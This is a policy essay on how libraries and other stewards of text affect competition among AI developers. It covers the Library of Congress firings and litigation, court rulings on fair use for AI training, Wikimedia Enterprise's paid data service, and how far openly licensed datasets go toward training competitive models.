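A steward's independence can also be fragile, as the Library of Congress found in May 2025. On 8 May President Trump fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, about a year before her ten-year term ended. Sherman's *Trump administration asks the Supreme Court to allow it to fire head* reports that conservatives had accused her of advancing a "woke" agenda. The next day the Copyright Office, which is part of the library, released an early version of its report on AI training. On 10 May the White House told Shira Perlmutter, who runs the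 office as Register of Copyrights, that she was fired too.

Trump named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Two other Justice Department officials arrived to take up senior posts, and library staff called the Capitol Police. The library's lawyer told the men they were not authorised to enter the Copyright Office. Deseret News' *Trump names former attorney as acting librarian of Congress* (2025) reports that they left willingly. Robert Newlen, a long-serving library official, had stepped in after Hayden's dismissal. He told employees that Congress had not yet given direction. The Library of Congress now lists Newlen as acting Librarian.

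Perlmutter sued, arguing that only a lawful Librarian could remove her and that Blanche was not one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, a trial judge refused to reinstate her, but an appeals court reinstated her by two votes to one in September 2025, finding that her removal was probably unlawful. The Supreme Court left that order in place on 30 June 2026, but Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) notes that this was "not a ruling on the merits". The administration has continued to argue for her removal in the appeals court.

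Perlmutter may have been fired over the AI report, but no court has established this. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, tied the firing to her refusal to "rubber-stamp" Elon Musk's efforts to train AI on copyrighted works, in a statement quoted by TheBlaze. Judge Florence Pan wrote that if Trump had fired her over the report, it would be "a grave intrusion" into the powers of Congress, according to The Washington Times (2025). The timing fits a firing over the report, but Hayden was fired before it came out, and the complaints about her were on other subjects.

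Neither dismissal is known to have involved a developer's request for the library's collections, so they are only indirect evidence about gatekeeping. But they show that a government can try to replace the leaders of a major library within days. If a library controls access, a new head could drop its conditions, favour one company or refuse another for political reasons. Material already released to everyone is safer from such interference. For example, the Dutch GPT-NL project can keep using its copies of the library's public-domain books no matter who runs the library.

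Some political control over a public steward is legitimate, since taxpayers need a way to remove a librarian who abuses the job. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in Perlmutter's case, thought the president could fire her because registering copyrights and making rules are executive work. The disagreement is about who should hold that power and over which duties.

In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have congressional leaders appoint the Librarian and the president choose the Register, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that it would make the Copyright Office much more political. Even so, the bill might give the library's collections more protection from a president, while giving less to the Register, who advises Congress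 on AI and copyright.

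## Does a steward spread power or concentrate it?

Whoever controls a library's collection has power over AI developers only if the developers cannot get the same text elsewhere. A library gains almost no leverage from a novel that sells second-hand for $8, because a developer that dislikes the library's terms can buy the book. A library with the only copy of a county history has complete control over that text, but a developer can easily do without it. A steward therefore needs a large amount of text that is both rare and useful before it can insist on much.

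### The ways around a library

The web is the cheapest alternative. FineWeb, a cleaned selection of web pages that Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 60 times as many as Harvard's books. Anyone can download it. Websites can block the programs that collect their text, but this hurts newcomers more than established developers, because companies that copied the pages earlier keep their copies.

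The web mostly lacks whole books, but pirate libraries offer them, including recent ones that a library could not release. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from such sites. Meta also took books from them.

A developer can also buy printed books. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning partnerships, to obtain as many books as possible. The company bought millions of copies, many of them used. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

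Suppose a used book costs $10 and scanning it costs another $10. Buying and scanning a million books would then cost $20 million, a small part of the hundreds of millions that a leading AI system costs to develop. A start-up with $5 million could not afford that. This method also works only for books that are on sale in quantity, so libraries have more leverage over the rest.

### What American courts have decided

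As in the Google Books cases, the AI rulings on fair use have depended mostly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the originals.

In *Bartz*, Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, partly because each scan replaced a paper copy and Anthropic did not share the files. But he ruled that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not.

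This reasoning does little to spread power. A company that buys and scans a million books may keep the scans, but passing them to a smaller rival would weaken its legal position, so each newcomer has to buy and scan the books again.

Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval to the settlement in July 2026. Authors and publishers will receive about $3,000 a book, and they have filed claims for about 91 percent of the more than 482,000 books covered. The settlement's administrator expected to make the first payments by 15 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026).

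At $20 a copy, buying and scanning those 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million. Piracy cost Anthropic far more, but the company could afford it, having raised $13 billion from investors in the month it agreed to settle. A similar bill would put most start-ups out of business. Because the case was settled, it will not bring Alsup's reasoning on fair use before an appeals court.

*Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after Alsup's ruling, also favoured the developer, but for a narrower reason. Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use "highly transformative", so the thirteen authors who sued "needed to win decisively" on market harm (quoted in Sookman, 2025), and they had not produced the evidence. Chhabria thought that better evidence would often defeat a developer, since a model can flood the market with competing books. The law professor Contreras (2026) summarises the ruling as meaning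 that training is "usually not fair use" and that Meta won because of the plaintiffs' "poor lawyering".

The two judges also differed over piracy. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training, whereas Alsup judged the building of a pirated library separately. In July 2026 Chhabria refused to let the authors appeal early on this point, though he called the issue "a difficult one" and wrote that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point", as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026) reports. Claims that Meta uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them are still pending, and AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* lists a hearing on them for 25 February 2027.

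### The text that Ross already had

The first American appeals court ruling on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, went against the developer, a start-up called Ross Intelligence. Its search engine answered legal questions with passages from court decisions and competed with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), describes what Ross copied and why.

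Ross had about ten million uncopyrighted court decisions. It lacked examples to teach its software which passages answered which questions, so it hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor wrote the questions using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law by Westlaw's editors. The passages labelled "great" were most often those Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

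The appeals court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The use was not fair because Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete with it directly.

Ross's software did not write new text, so the ruling does not decide whether developers may train chatbots on books. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the ruling's reasoning in the pending chatbot cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights-holders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Dave Hansen took the opposite view in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calling the decision a disservice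 to fair use.

The case suggests that free text alone may not produce competition. Ross had the public-domain documents, but its established rival owned the expert notes that made them easy to learn from and had used those notes to train its own AI search tool. A library could give one company a similar advantage if it released plain scans to everyone but gave only that company the corrected text and subject labels. Harvard avoided this by publishing its labels.

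Ross also shows how much a lawsuit can cost a small company. It shut down its service in 2021, five years before the appeals court ruled, and blamed the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Even a start-up with a good fair use argument might not survive long enough to win. Library text that is clearly free to use is therefore valuable to such a company, though it may matter little to a rich developer with its own legal department.

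### Who gains under each design

Libraries can share text in four basic ways, and each favours different users.

| Design | Largest developers | Small companies | University researchers | Steward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive deal | One gets text its rivals lack | Must wait, or find another copy | Depends on the contract | Gets scanning or money, loses freedom to share |
| Open release | Save some money | Get text they could not afford to scan | Get text they can share and check | Earns no fees and has little control afterwards |
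| Academic-only access | Can buy and scan common books | Get nothing for commercial work | Get newer books as well as old ones | Keeps control, must check users |
| Paid access | Can easily pay | Depends on the price and what stays free | Depends on discounts | Earns income, may come to depend on big customers |

An exclusive deal does the most harm when the text is rare. If a company has sole rights to a library's scan of a common novel, a rival can buy another copy for about $20. But a rival can't get the text at any price when the library holds the only copy, unless the library scans it again. Google's early contracts fell somewhere between these cases because they restricted the libraries' scans but not the paper books.

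Open release is the best of the four for small companies, though it helps large ones too. Suppose a library releases a million books that would cost $20 million to buy and scan. A developer with a $500 million budget saves 4 percent of its budget, while a start-up with $5 million gets books it could not have afforded. The release narrows the gap in access to text, but the larger developer still has the same advantage in computing power.

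Academic-only access has had a stronger legal case since the *Ross* ruling, because a researcher who publishes findings is much less like a competitor than a company that sells a product. But it excludes small companies, as HathiTrust's plan does. A library could limit that exclusion by letting companies use public-domain text freely and restricting only books still in copyright. Dutch law and contracts have produced roughly this arrangement at the KB.

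Whether paid access spreads or concentrates power depends largely on how the steward sets the price. Norway's library pays about €4 million a year for newspaper text. Google could easily pay such a fee, but a five-person company could not. A fee that rose with a customer's revenue would be fairer to newcomers, though the steward would have to check the revenue figures. A steward can also leave the text free and charge for something else.

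### Charging for delivery at Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, took this last approach in 2021 by launching a paid service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Customers pay for a fast, reliable feed of articles and edits in a form computers can easily use, plus technical support and a guaranteed level of service. They don't pay for permission to use the articles, because volunteers write them under a free licence.

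Google became the first paying customer in 2022. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers too. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, has had the service for free.

Anyone can read Wikipedia, download complete copies of it and use its public API without paying. Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid data service, also has a free tier with monthly limits. A student can therefore train a model on the same articles as Google, though perhaps on a copy that is a few weeks old. The licence requires both of them to credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms, but it is unsettled how far those duties apply to a trained model.

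Heavy users have a reason to pay because they need current text and impose costs on the foundation. The foundation reported in 2025 that bots accounted for 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. Paying customers get better service than they would by scraping, and their money helps support the servers.

The service brought in about $3.4 million in the financial year 2023–24, or roughly 2 percent of the foundation's revenue. Its customer list has grown since. The foundation has said that it will keep the service below 30 percent of its revenue to avoid depending on a few technology companies.

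This is probably the best model of paid access for spreading power, because nobody has to negotiate before starting work. But libraries cannot copy all of it. Companies have a reason to keep paying for fresh text from Wikipedia because it changes every second, whereas a company that has downloaded a good copy of a book from 1885 needs no subscription. A library would have to sell services such as fast delivery of new scans, improved text extraction or custom selections. It could also charge for a retrieval service, since a chatbot that looks up passages needs repeated access.

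### Whether permitted text is enough for a newcomer

Two large open datasets test how far a developer can get without pirated books or ordinary web scraping.

Common Corpus contains about 2 trillion tokens of text that is in the public domain or under a free licence. About 886 billion (44 percent) are in its cultural collection, mainly old books and newspapers that libraries and archives had digitised. That collection is more than three and a half times the size of Harvard's release. Pleias, the French company that led the work, has used the dataset to train small models with 350 million to 3 billion parameters. They perform about as well as some other small multilingual models, so they are useful for simple tasks but cannot compete with a leading chatbot.

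The Common Pile has about 8 terabytes of raw text from 30 sources. More than half of it is computer code, and library scans of old books supply only a few percent. Almost all of the text is in English. The team used a filtered version to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

The larger run is easy to compare with Meta's Llama 2, which came in the same size and was also trained on 2 trillion tokens. On a broad test of school and professional knowledge, Comma scored about 50 percent and Llama 2 about 46. Comma was also better at writing code. But on a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, Comma scored about 64 percent and Llama 2 about 76. Permitted text includes many scientific papers and official documents but fewer blogs about cooking or sport, which may explain the difference.

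So permitted text could produce a model about as good as one trained on unrestricted text, given the same size and amount of training. This matters because developers had often argued that useful models couldn't be trained without unlicensed copyrighted works. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, two years before Comma, and both are far behind the best models of December 2026. No model trained only on permitted text is known to come close to those.

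Computing power explains much of the gap. A common rule estimates the number of calculations in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the larger Comma run, that gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²² calculations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, or 450 times as many.

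If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, Comma's run would cost about $120,000 and the Llama run about $53 million. These rough estimates cover a single successful run and exclude salaries, failed experiments and post-training. The leading developers have since spent far more. A university or a small company could raise $120,000, but libraries cannot make up the difference between that and $53 million by releasing more books.

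Text would also run short at that scale. Common Corpus and all of HathiTrust together would total perhaps 6.4 trillion tokens before removing duplicates, less than half of what the 2024 Llama model was trained on. Most of HathiTrust's text is also in copyright. A newcomer could train on the best text several times, but would still have less variety.

Most newcomers therefore start from a model that a large company has trained, as Norway's library did with Google's Gemma. They then depend on whoever releases the next base model and sets its licence.

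The largest developers use open datasets too. The Common Corpus paper reports that Anthropic has used the dataset. A newcomer loses nothing when a rich company downloads the same file, so this is no argument against open release, but it limits how far release can shift the balance between them.

### When the steward becomes the bottleneck

If every library with a copy of a rare book sends requests to one shared service, nobody can avoid the service's terms by asking elsewhere. This gives the libraries more leverage over developers than any one of them would have, but it also lets them do more damage, because doctoral students and start-ups have no alternative either. The service may also have little reason to hurry, because it loses nothing by turning down a small user, while approving a bad request could embarrass it.

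New restrictions also mainly affect companies that start late. Anthropic keeps the books it bought, Google keeps its scans, and other companies keep the web pages they copied before websites began to block them. If all libraries closed their collections to AI training tomorrow, the companies that already have the most text would be affected least. Refusing access to private archives affects old and new companies more equally, because the large developers mostly do not have that material yet.

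Libraries could reduce the danger by keeping copies of the shared files in more than one institution, publishing standard terms and answering requests by a fixed date. A user who was turned down could then compare the decision with other decisions and appeal. These steps would not require a library to release a donor's private letters.

Funding from AI companies creates a different weakness. A library that has hired staff with a company's money will find it harder to refuse that company's next request, and a rival may not bother to ask. There is no evidence that Harvard or Oxford has refused a rival to please the AI companies that fund their work. A funding limit like Wikimedia's 30 percent would help, as would a promise to offer every developer the donor's terms.

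Governments can also favour some developers over others. The Dutch and Norwegian projects both train on newspaper text that a private competitor would have to negotiate for without state backing.

Both governments have a reasonable defence. Few companies would pay to build a good model for a language with only a few million speakers, so a public project may fill a gap rather than crowd anyone out. Norway's free models may also help local companies more than access to the newspapers would. The favouritism is harder to justify if a private developer wants to compete. The fairest response would be to offer the developer the same text at a price based on the company's size, but publishers would have to agree.
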